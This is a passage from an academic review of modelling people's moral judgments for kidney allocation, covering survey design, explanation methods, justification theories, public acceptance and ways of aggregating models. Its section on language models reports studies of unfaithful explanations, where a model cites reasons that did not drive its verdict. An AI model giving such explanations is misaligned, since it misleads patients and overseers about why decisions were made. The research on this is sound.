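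We can't tell from the weight which of these reasons a participant had. Suppose a survey describes two patients identically, except that one drank heavily. The first participant assumes the drinker's kidney would last six years less and subtracts 0.2 from his score for each year, or 1.2 in total. The second ignores survival and subtracts 1.2 for blame. Each has a 23% chance of choosing the drinker, so the fitted weight on heavy drinking is −1.2 for both.

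Researchers could separate the two by stating both facts and varying them independently. The table shows how often each participant would then choose the drinker.

| Drinking shortens the new kidney's life | Drinking caused the disease | Participant who cares about survival | Participant who cares about blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 23% | 23% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 23% |
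| No | No | 50% | 50% |

Each person would need to judge all four versions, because averages can hide whether people care about different things or all care about both survival and blame. If half the participants cared only about survival and half only about blame, 37% of choices in the second row would go to the drinker. If everyone cared about both at half strength, the figure would be 35%.

Participants would also have to believe the descriptions. Someone who reads that drinking does not affect the transplant may doubt it, so researchers should ask participants how long they expect the kidney to last. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that nobody can be certain whether drinking caused a particular patient's disease, so a more realistic survey would give the probability that it did, and vary that probability.

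Keswani and colleagues' study of changing answers described patients by eight features, including drinks per day before diagnosis, the years of life a patient would gain and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Outside the repeated pairs, they set each feature at random, so the weight for drinking in their models is its effect when the stated prognosis is the same. Survival is therefore a less likely reason for that weight, although participants might still expect a drinker to relapse.

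In a later survey by Hosseini and colleagues, most people counted drinking, smoking or drug use against a patient even though it had no medical effect. They were hardly more lenient towards a patient who could not have known the risks, so blame doesn't seem to explain their judgments. Some participants may simply disapprove of heavy drinkers, which the patient would have even better grounds to reject as a reason than blame.

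This also limits how well the models can explain why people disagree, another use that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest for them. Two participants may give drinking different weights even though both care only about survival, because they disagree about how long drinkers' kidneys last. Others may give it the same weight for different reasons.

### How well people know what moved them

Asking participants for their reasons would be simpler than running the experiment, but it works only if they know what their reasons were. Keswani and colleagues compared what people said about their decisions with the models fitted to their choices. The 132 participants who completed all five sessions rated each feature's influence from −3 to +3 and ranked the eight features. They could also describe their strategy in words.

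Surprisingly, the ratings fitted worst for the people who gave the steadiest answers, though the difference between groups was only borderline significant. Keswani and colleagues think these participants relied on very few features but still reported several as important. The rating scale may also contribute. Someone who rates one feature 3 and another 1 implies that the first counts three times as much, and she can't say that it counts thirty times as much. Rankings don't have this problem, and the groups did not differ significantly on them.

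People seem to know fairly well how much weight they give each attribute in choices without moral stakes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, then reported how much weight they had given each of nine attributes. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding everyone who used only one lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

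Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate than the participant about how the participant had decided. This suggests that participants were not just inferring their weights from their own choices. They were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes, and their accounts of which shortcuts they used were only loosely related to the shortcuts the models detected.

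Earlier research on such choices often found less self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues argue that studies in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated it by assuming that everyone weighs and adds up all the attributes. In their own studies, only 40% of participants seemed to do so. Kidney research could repeat this mistake if it uses a linear model, which could make a person's accurate report of using a threshold look wrong.

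However, people can know how much weight they gave a factor without knowing why. A participant can report correctly that drinking counted heavily in her choices and still be wrong about whether it counted because of survival or because of blame.

In psychology, confabulation is a sincere but invented account of one's own reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour this way. In one of their demonstrations, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They attributed their choice to the stockings' quality, and nobody mentioned position.

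Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described a similar pattern in moral judgment, which they called moral dumbfounding. In their best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and neither is harmed. Many people condemned the act and gave reasons that the story ruled out, such as the risk to a child. When an interviewer pointed this out, they often kept their verdict but admitted they could not give a reason. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants did not believe the story's assurances that no harm would follow. Those participants did have a reason, which the researchers had wrongly assumed the story ruled out.

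A participant in a kidney survey might likewise say she rejected a drinker because his transplant would fail, since this sounds better than saying she disapproves of him. If she still rejected him in the versions where drinking has no effect on the kidney, and said she believed that it had none, her stated reason would not explain her choices.

People's stated reasons are therefore a poor standard for judging whether a model has explained their choices, since a model could match those reasons and still be wrong about what moved people. But a reason somebody made up afterwards can still be a good one. If the drinker's kidney really would fail years earlier, that counts in the other patient's favour, whatever the participant was thinking. The hospital would then have to apply the same standard to patients who never drank but whose kidneys would fail equally early. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar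 argue more generally in *Beyond Verdicts* that a justification is valuable only if whoever gives it would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases.

### Ways of producing a reason

With an interpretable model, a hospital can see exactly how much each feature changed the prediction. The two-stage model described earlier can also show, for example, that drinking counted only above a certain amount. But as the drinking example shows, even an exact account of the features may not include the reason.

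An opaque model, such as a neural network, needs an explanation after the fact. One common method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Here, the method divides a prediction among the features. Suppose a network gives a patient a 70% chance of being chosen if he has neither drunk heavily nor committed a crime, 60% if he has done one, and 20% if he has done both. The method adds the two facts in each possible order and averages their effects. Adding drinking first lowers the chance by 10 points, and adding it after the crime lowers it by 40. The average is 25 points for drinking and, by the same arithmetic, 25 for the crime.

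The shares correctly add up to the 50 points he lost. But a letter saying that he lost 25 points for drinking would mislead him, because he would have lost 10 for drinking alone, and most of the loss came from the combination.

A counterfactual explanation tells the patient what would have changed the result, such as "had you been 50, you would have received the kidney". Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed this approach for automated decisions in 2018. People can find a counterfactual by changing a fact and running the model again, without understanding how the model works internally. In the example above, the patient would have had a 60% chance without the drinking, and also a 60% chance without the crime. Both counterfactuals are true, so whoever writes the letter can choose which fact to emphasise.

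Counterfactuals are useful for finding mistakes. If the patient reads in the letter that two fewer drinks a day would have changed the result, he may notice that the hospital recorded his drinking wrongly. An auditor can also change a patient's race in the data and see whether the prediction changes. But counterfactuals are less useful to a kidney patient than to someone refused a loan, who may be able to earn more and apply again. A patient of 65 can't become 50, and the counterfactual doesn't include a reason why being 50 should matter.

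The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson instead had a program learn principles from ethicists' verdicts. In their best-known example, a patient refuses treatment, and a health worker must accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The researchers scored each option by how far it satisfied or violated the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy. From a few cases, the program learned that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or forgo a great deal of good.

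A principle like this is closer to a justification because it is stated in moral terms. A program trained on experts' verdicts about who should get a kidney might learn that past drinking counts only as far as it shortens the life of the transplant, so a patient could see from the principle that nobody had blamed him for drinking. But somebody has to choose the experts and duties and then score each case, so people who disagree about drinking could simply disagree about the scores. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the Andersons had limited success but credit them with pointing towards the hybrid method.

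### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write the patient a letter that mentions survival or blame, but the letter might give a bad reason, or a good one that played no part in the verdict. Researchers have mostly studied the first problem. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral abilities. In 33 of them, researchers asked the models to justify their verdicts, and in 27 they assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the verdicts depended on the reasons given.

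The tests of quality have become more favourable to the models. In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had people compare moral analyses by six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with analyses by members of the public. On published cases, four models did better than the public at identifying what mattered, but only GPT-4o did better at giving reasons why it mattered. On new cases that included irrelevant details, three models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and none differed significantly from the public at giving reasons.

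Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new cases. They may really have been no better, or the assessors may have missed what was good about their answers. The assessors may also have responded to differences in style, which Kilov and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the results.

The models' trouble with irrelevant details seems to have largely disappeared. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, one of the researchers, describes a later test with 1,000 cases in which distracting material had little effect on which features models picked out.

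Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, a task philosophers had done for an earlier benchmark. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. When the same models were asked to analyse the dilemmas, their answers covered 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify more moral reasons than their ordinary answers include.

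However, four much smaller and older models captured 81% to 86%, so the test barely separates strong models from weak ones. It shows that language models can easily list relevant considerations, but not that they weigh them well. A good list for the kidney patient would probably include both survival and blame, but he still wouldn't know which one determined the decision in his case.

Researchers have to test whether a model's explanations are faithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines a faithful explanation as one that often cites the concepts with large effects on the model's answer and seldom cites those with negligible effects. Suppose removing a patient's drinking from the description changes a model's choice in 60 of 100 cases. If the model's explanations mention drinking in only five of the 100 cases and transplant survival in 90, they are unfaithful even if they sound sensible.

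Some recent studies check only whether a model's reasons fit its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to dilemmas such as whether to steal a drug to save a life. Language models graded the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The graders placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for typical adults. Most models' reasons fitted their choices, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give higher-stage reasons for choices that the graders associated with lower stages.

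This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts, so it is unclear what makes a choice belong to a lower stage. The test can also miss unfaithful explanations, because an invented reason may fit the choice.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested more directly whether a model can report what drives its choices. They trained GPT-4o to choose as 100 invented characters would. Each character used random weights for five attributes to choose between items of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. The training data included the choices but not the weights. GPT-4o then reported how heavily it weighed each attribute, and its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights estimated from its choices. Without this training, the correlation was 0.10, so the trained model was not just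 guessing what people usually want. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

So language models can report their own weights with some accuracy, and training can make those reports more accurate. The correlations are in the same range as people's in the film study, though the methods differ too much for a close comparison. But these were not moral choices, and the models reported only weights. If a model accurately reported a large weight for drinking, the patient would still have the same question.

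Models can also agree with people's verdicts while attributing different motives to the person being judged. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how five models and two groups of people judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models broadly matched people's ranking of the doctor's character. But when the doctor reported the fraud, all five models rated the doctor's desire to help others higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, while people's ratings of that motive did not change. People instead rated the doctor as more hostile towards colleagues, and most of the models did not. A hospital that used such a model to explain the public's verdict could therefore misstate the public's reasons even if the model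 predicted the verdict correctly.

Asking a model to reason at length may not solve the problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so made verdicts only slightly more stable. Lazar says that current models can easily justify either side of a question, and suggests checking whether their judgments fit together across cases. His group wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered by strength, and tested whether a model's preference for a statement grew with the statement's strength. The best models scored between 70% and 80%. In the kidney case, a model that cites drinking as its reason should be at least as hard on someone who had ten drinks a day as on someone who had five.

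If a hospital used a small fitted model to rank patients and a language model to write the letters to them, the letters would hide what the fitted model leaves unexplained. The weight for drinking doesn't show whether participants cared about survival or blame, and the letters would probably give whichever reason sounded more acceptable. A patient might then spend his appeal proving that his kidney would last, when the participants whose answers decided his case had never doubted it.

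### What would count as justifying the decision to him

The hospital could avoid inventing a reason by telling the patient only what it knows, which is that most people surveyed count heavy drinking against a patient. Whether that could justify the decision depends on what a justification must do.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Snoswell and colleagues cite him for the idea that people who disagree show each other respect by justifying themselves to one another. In Scanlon's view, each person's objection to a principle has to be answered on its own merits, and many people's small objections cannot together outweigh one person's serious one. The number of participants who would refuse the patient therefore does not count against his objection.

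A hospital following Scanlon would compare what the patient who drank loses under a rule against past drinkers with what someone else would lose without it. If a transplanted kidney would last as long in him as in the other patient, both stand to lose about the same amount, and he could reasonably ask for an equal chance. The hospital might reply that he had a fair opportunity to avoid the risk and the other patient did not. Scanlon thinks such opportunities can weaken a complaint, but the reply depends on facts about this patient's life, such as when he began drinking and what help he could get, and a survey that gives only the number of drinks doesn't include them.

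Rawls developed the idea of public reason for societies whose members disagree about religion and morality. It applies to the use of political power, and requires that laws on the most basic questions rest on reasons that citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably expect one another to accept. Allocating organs under a national policy is arguably such a question. The survival of a transplant would qualify as a public reason, but a religious belief that drinking is sinful would not. Blame is harder to classify, because people can believe in it without being religious but disagree deeply about when someone deserves to suffer for a past choice. The weight for drinking combines all these participants' answers, so a hospital that relies on it can't tell how much of it comes from public reasons.

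Rawls does let citizens decide by majority vote between policies that each have adequate public reasons behind them, and the losers then have grounds to accept the result. Freedman and colleagues' survey differs from such a vote, though the hospital could argue that it settles the matter in the same way. The participants did not represent the public and did not know that they were voting on anything, and the patient had no vote and no chance to persuade them.

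Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed a standard specifically for limits on health care, which they call accountability for reasonableness. They expected people to go on disagreeing about the right principles, so they set conditions for a fair process:

- The decision and the grounds for it must be public.
- The grounds must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
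- Patients must be able to challenge a decision, and the institution must be able to revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Someone must make sure that the institution meets the other conditions.

A fitted model does well on publicity because a hospital can publish its weights, whereas a surgeon may leave no record of what he considered. The relevance condition is harder to meet. A survey can show that many people think a patient's drinking is relevant, but fair-minded people in Daniels and Sabin's sense look for terms they can justify to one another, and survey participants don't have to justify their answers. The hospital would still need to explain why drinking is relevant to meeting health needs. It could point to transplant survival, but if it pointed only to majority opinion, the patient would still want to know why most people hold that view.

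The right to challenge a decision also requires a stated reason. If the hospital tells the patient only that most people count heavy drinking against him, he can correct the number of drinks in his record, but he cannot disprove that the public holds this view. If it tells him that drinkers' transplants fail sooner, he can submit his test results, and the hospital can change his ranking if the results show that his transplant would not fail sooner.

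## Whether people accept the reasons and the judge

The patient who drank might reject an honest and relevant reason from the hospital, or accept a bad one because it came from someone he trusted. Whether people accept a reason is therefore a separate question from whether it justifies the decision. Researchers can study acceptance by experiment, but they have mostly studied bystanders, who had nothing to lose from the decision.

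### Expecting a justification

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked whether people expect machines to justify moral decisions as humans do. Each participant read the cases of eight real defendants from Florida who were being considered for bail, which lets a defendant go free before trial. A human assessed four of the defendants and an AI program assessed the other four. In one study, with 200 people, the human or program advised a judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, with 194 people, the human or program made the bail decision.

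Participants rated statements about eight kinds of responsibility from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). In both studies, they agreed most strongly that the human or program should justify its advice or decision. On this statement, ratings were 0.17 points lower for AI advisers than for human ones, and did not differ significantly between AI and human decision-makers. Participants distinguished more sharply between humans and programs on other statements, and were less willing to agree that a program had the skills or authority for the task. So people can expect a program to give reasons even when they doubt that it should be making the decision.

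Nobody in these studies saw a justification, so the results don't show what kind would satisfy people. Lima and colleagues say the result supports interpretable systems, but such systems might satisfy only the participants who wanted to know which facts the program used.

People also give up nothing by agreeing that a program should justify itself. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) had 172 people in the UK divide 100 points among five good qualities, so that giving more to one left less for the others. Participants gave accuracy, impartiality and consistency more points than interpretability or empathy. People may therefore want reasons, but not if getting them makes the decisions worse. In liver allocation, though, accuracy can mean correctly predicting who will survive. The kidney models are accurate if they match people's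 opinions, which participants might value less.

### Rating reasons without knowing the source

When people don't know who wrote a moral explanation, they tend to rate a language model's at least as highly as a human's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates in a philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. They paired GPT-4's answers with the best student answers and had 286 US adults compare each pair on ten qualities. Only seven participants guessed that a computer had written some of the answers.

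The typical participant preferred GPT-4's answer in 1.4 more pairs than the student's, averaged over the ten qualities. GPT-4 had its largest lead, three pairs, on intelligence and no lead on compassion. Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and 80% of them identified the computer's answer in more than half the pairs.

Many participants said they could identify the computer's answers by their word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, so word choice and length may also have raised GPT-4's ratings. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style. The questions were also easy. For example, most people already understand why robbing someone at gunpoint is wrong. None of the questions required an explanation of why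 one of two deserving people should go without.

Other researchers have used harder questions from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. *Scientific American* reported a study by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. However, some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

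In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match. In a pilot study, people who saw both answers without labels preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. A panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics preferred GPT-4's in 55.5% of cases, but the panel was too small to distinguish this from an even split.

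In the main experiment, 642 people each considered five of the dilemmas under one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that reading good advice may not explain all of the rise from 27.4% to 46.8%, because the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemma said whether they would rather ask a human expert or an AI, while the others said which answer was more useful. Revealing the source lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points, and this comparison is cleaner because only the labels differed.

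These comparisons used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so people might rate the models of 2026 differently. The participants were also rating advice that a stranger was free to ignore. A patient may judge the reasons for his place in the ranking by a stricter standard, because he can't ignore the ranking.

### Machines that decide and machines that advise

People object to machines making moral decisions more than their ratings of machines' moral advice would suggest. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), report nine studies of driving, law, medicine and war. In the first, about 240 people read that either a human driver or a computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car. They rated how permissible this was on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program. The gap is large, but 2.80 is just below the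 midpoint, so the average participant was closer to undecided about the program than to firmly opposed.

Participants preferred human decision-makers to machines in medical and military cases even when the decision had turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Their aversion to machines decreased when the machine only advised and a human made the final decision. Describing the machine as more expert also reduced it, but only when the description made the machine's advantage very obvious.

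Letting a human override the machine may not have the same effect. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, asked 296 people in three surveys whether humans or computers should make decisions in 18 settings. Telling participants that humans could override the computer made no significant difference. This may be because the computer still decides whenever nobody steps in, whereas a computer that only advises leaves every decision to a person. Most interviewees in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* asked for human oversight, and a hospital that wants to provide it may need to do more than add an override.

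For kidney exchange, one of the 18 settings, the average answer was close to the midpoint between humans and computers. Kramer and colleagues then had 177 other people read a short article explaining how an exchange works, and their answers moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. Some versions of the article added that computers were thought to achieve higher success rates, or that some exchanges already used them. In the combined results, even the version with neither claim shifted people's answers, so understanding the task may have been enough to change them. But everyone read some version of the article, so part of the change could have come from answering the same question twice.

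The article explained the task, not any particular decision. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation makes people more willing to accept a machine's decision, which would require showing the same decision to some people with the reasons and to others without them.

The British survey on livers found more support for AI than one might expect from Bigman and Gray's results. Of the participants, 69% found the use of AI in liver allocation acceptable, compared with 84% for its use in medicine generally, and 10.5% said it would make them less likely to donate their organs. Most expected AI to be less biased and more consistent than humans. However, 73% thought it was less likely to consider the nuances of individual cases, and 62% agreed that it would dehumanise healthcare. The question was about using AI in allocation, which participants could have taken to include giving advice.

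### Feedback that a random draw produced

Sinnott-Armstrong's team tested how much the supposed source of a message affects people's choices about who gets a kidney. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020), participants received an assessment of their own values that the researchers had assigned at random.

In one experiment, 322 people first rated 14 statements about which facts should decide who gets a kidney, none of which mentioned life expectancy or dependents. Some participants then read an AI's assessment that they cared more about a patient's life expectancy than about how many dependents the patient had. Others read the reverse, and a control group got no assessment. Everyone then made 20 choices between a patient who would live longer and a patient with more dependents. In a later experiment with 369 people, some of the assessments came from "expert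 psychologists" instead. The table shows the average percentage of choices that favored the patient who would live longer.

| Supposed source and message | 322 people | 369 people |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 45 | 40 |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56 | 45 |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40 | 42 |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | – | 60 |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependents | – | 42 |

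Only the psychologists' message about life expectancy had a clear effect. If the AI's version had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 6% of the time in the smaller experiment and 15% of the time in the larger one. The messages about dependents had no significant effect, whether they came from the psychologists or the AI. The headline on Chan, Doyle and colleagues' poster, that even fake feedback from AI can influence people's moral judgments, is therefore stronger than the evidence.

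Before choosing, two other groups in the smaller experiment had to say whether they agreed with the AI's assessment. Those who rejected the AI's claim that they cared more about dependents gave the kidney to the patient who would live longer 81% of the time. The groups were small and the researchers had not planned the comparison, but the result suggests that many people knew their own priorities and did not simply defer to the AI.

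The psychologists' message raised the figure by 20 percentage points, but it only gave a randomly chosen description of the participant. It gave no reason to favour a patient who would live longer, so participants can't have been responding to a good reason. Chan, Doyle and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted a psychologist's test to reveal their preferences, or may just have responded to the word "expert".

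This matters for the surgeon who consults a model of his own judgment, because the model's prediction is also a statement about his values. If he reads that he would normally favour patient B and then chooses B, his choice is weak evidence that the prediction was right. The problem gets worse if the hospital adds his choice to the training data, since a mistaken prediction would then appear correct. The hospital could avoid this by recording his choice before he sees the prediction.

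### A good reason or a trusted source

Meincke and colleagues varied the source of a reason while keeping the reason the same, which measures the effect of the source. To test whether people accept a reason because it is good, researchers need to vary the quality of the reason and keep the source the same.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) comes close to testing whether people accept both the reasons and the judge. ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents, showed them advice for or against the sacrifice, and attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The advice influenced people's judgments, although the researchers did not consider its arguments particularly deep. Aharoni and colleagues report that such advice has a similar influence whether people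 believe it comes from a language model or a moral adviser.

The analysis included only the 767 people who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, and they may have differed from those who did not. But if people tend to accept whichever argument they read, a hospital can't treat a patient's acceptance of its letter as evidence that the letter gave a good reason.

People can also accept a conclusion while distrusting its source. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, some participants agreed with a robot's advice but refused to credit its moral reasoning. When they followed the advice, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. A patient denied a kidney might likewise think a computer should not judge him and still accept that the kidney would last longer in someone else.

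People's trust in a machine also depends on what it recommends. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with 2,604 people, in which Myers and Everett (2025) found that people especially distrusted utilitarian advisers, which recommend whatever does the most good overall, even at someone's expense. People also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. They might therefore distrust a hospital more if its model favours whoever would gain the most years than if it favours whoever has waited longest.

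### When the programmers become visible

People may judge a machine differently once they think about who programmed it. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 US adults whether it was permissible to divert a runaway mine train so that it would kill one miner instead of four. Each participant read one of four versions of the scenario.

| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible |
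|---|---|
| A repairman's | 71.1% |
| A robot's | 71.1% |
| A robot's, after reading that engineers had programmed it | 61.8% |
| The engineers', in programming the robot to do it | 62.9% |

Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot's action by about nine percentage points, although the action and its results were the same. Chen and Xie offer two explanations. One is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, and people may object to the rule. The other is that people may object to letting a machine make such a decision, and mentioning the engineers may remind them that somebody chose to let it.

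Both objections could apply to a kidney model. A surgeon who holds drinking against a patient affects only that decision, but a model's weight for drinking lowers the score of every heavy drinker on the list. If a hospital publishes the names of those who chose the features, people may judge the policy more harshly than if it seemed to come from a computer. Meincke and colleagues consider letting people read AI advice before they learn its source, but warn that this raises questions about manipulation. Hiding from a patient how the hospital ranked him would also conflict with Daniels and Sabin's requirement that the grounds for a decision be public.

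Chen and Xie asked what was permissible but not whom to blame. Lima and colleagues asked about blame, and participants blamed AI programs and humans to a similar, low degree. However, participants could rate only the program or person that gave the advice or made the decision, not the court or the developers. Neither study therefore shows whether a patient would hold the surgeon, the hospital, the programmers or the survey participants answerable.

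Chen and Xie also cite Kneer and Viehoff (2025), who found that when resources are scarce, people are more likely to say that an AI should put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit than that a human should. A model that accurately predicts people's own choices in the kidney surveys may therefore not choose as they want a machine to. The liver survey gives some evidence against this worry. It randomly assigned participants to say what either a transplant committee or an AI should consider, and both groups valued urgency, likely survival and past alcohol use, among other factors. But people could agree on the factors and still want a machine to weigh them differently.

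### The people who would lose

None of these experiments presented a fitted model's reasons to people who could miss out on a kidney because of its prediction. The closest evidence about transplant staff is an interview study, described by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, of US clinicians, who would use such a system but would not be waiting for an organ themselves. They were cautiously optimistic about AI in liver allocation but had concerns, including about explainability and fairness.

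A patient who is refused a transplant has a motive to reject any reason he is given, so his rejection alone would not show that the reason was bad. But he also knows things about his own case that a bystander doesn't. Researchers could show people on the waiting list different versions of a refusal letter, some citing transplant survival and others citing only public opinion, and vary whether the letter says a doctor or a model made the decision. They could then ask each person whether they accept the letter and what they would challenge in it, which would help separate disappointment from objections the hospital ought to answer.

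## From individual models to an allocation policy

A hospital allocating a kidney cannot follow a separate model for every person surveyed. When some models rank patient A first and others rank patient B first, someone has to choose how to combine them, and that choice can decide who gets the kidney.

### Averages and votes

One way to combine individual models into a policy is to average everyone's weights and rank patients by the resulting score. Another is to use each person's model to predict their choice and count the predictions as votes. Noothigattu and colleagues developed the voting idea in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), with models of about 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. A car can't run a million models before a crash, so they averaged the models into one in advance. In their tests, the averaged model usually chose the option that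 would have won the vote.

The two methods sometimes disagree. Suppose patient A would gain three more years of life than patient B, but B has waited two years longer. The table shows how three invented people weigh these facts.

| Person | Weight per year of life | Weight per year waited | A's total minus B's | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5 | B |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5 | B |
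| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5 | A |
| Average of the three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 | A |

B wins the vote by two to one, but the averaged weights favour A because averaging, unlike voting, takes into account how large a difference each person sees between the patients. The two people who prefer B see only a small difference, while the third sees a large one.

A third method is to add up everyone's totals, which here gives 1.5 in A's favour. If each model is a weighted sum, this always picks the same patient as averaging the weights:

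$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cdot x = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\Big)\cdot x$$

Here *m* is the number of people, *w*<sub>i</sub> lists person *i*'s weights, and *x* lists the differences between the patients. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* uses this result to defend averaging. The option that scores best on the averaged weights also gives people the highest total utility, where a person's utility is a number for how good they consider a result.

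The defence works only if one person's points are worth the same as another's. Making each person's weights add up to 1, as in the example, does not ensure this, because the result depends on the units. If researchers measured waiting time in months and rescaled the weights to add up to 1 again, the average would narrowly favour B, although nobody had changed their mind. The vote would stay the same. If the weights are taken straight from a logistic model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights and therefore more influence.

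Averaging and voting both give little influence to a minority that disagrees in the same way every time. Suppose 60 of 100 people subtract a point for past heavy drinking, the other 40 ignore it, and two patients differ only in whether they drank heavily. The heavy drinker loses under both the vote and the averaged weight of −0.6. If the same choice comes up a thousand times, a heavy drinker loses every time, and the 40 people never affect who gets a kidney. Drawing one person's weights at random for each kidney, much as Freedman's simulated exchange did, would pick one of the 40 people in 40% of cases. The patients would then tie, and if a coin flip broke the tie, heavy drinkers would win in 20% of all cases.

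### How the lung weights came about

The US policy for allocating lungs is the closest real policy to an averaged model. Since 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation policy, has used a system for lungs called continuous distribution, which ranks candidates by a score out of 100. A rating scale converts each attribute, such as medical urgency, into a number from 0 to 1, and the attribute's weight is the number of points a rating of 1 earns.

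The old lung allocation rules sorted candidates into 36 classes and ranked them only within each class (Miller and Alcorn, 2021, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*). A very sick candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor could not rank above a less urgent one 249 miles away, because one class ended at 250. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) approximated these rules with a points score to find the weights they implied, and distance made up 81% of the score.

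That figure exaggerates the importance of distance. A percentage weight depends on the range of values compared, and here the range ran from a candidate at the donor's hospital to one 4,415 nautical miles away. With more realistic distances, distance still counted most, but for far less than 81%.

The network then asked people what the weights should be, using the analytic hierarchy process, a method for turning comparisons into weights. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, describes the steps:

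1. The lung committee chose six attributes: medical urgency, survival after transplant, biology that makes a candidate hard to match, being under 18, having once donated an organ, and ease of getting the lungs to the patient.
2. Participants compared the attributes in pairs. They said which should matter more, all else being equal, and how much more, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely).
3. Software converted these ratings into percentage weights.
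4. The network combined the weights in two ways, once with every participant counting equally and once with each of six groups counting equally.

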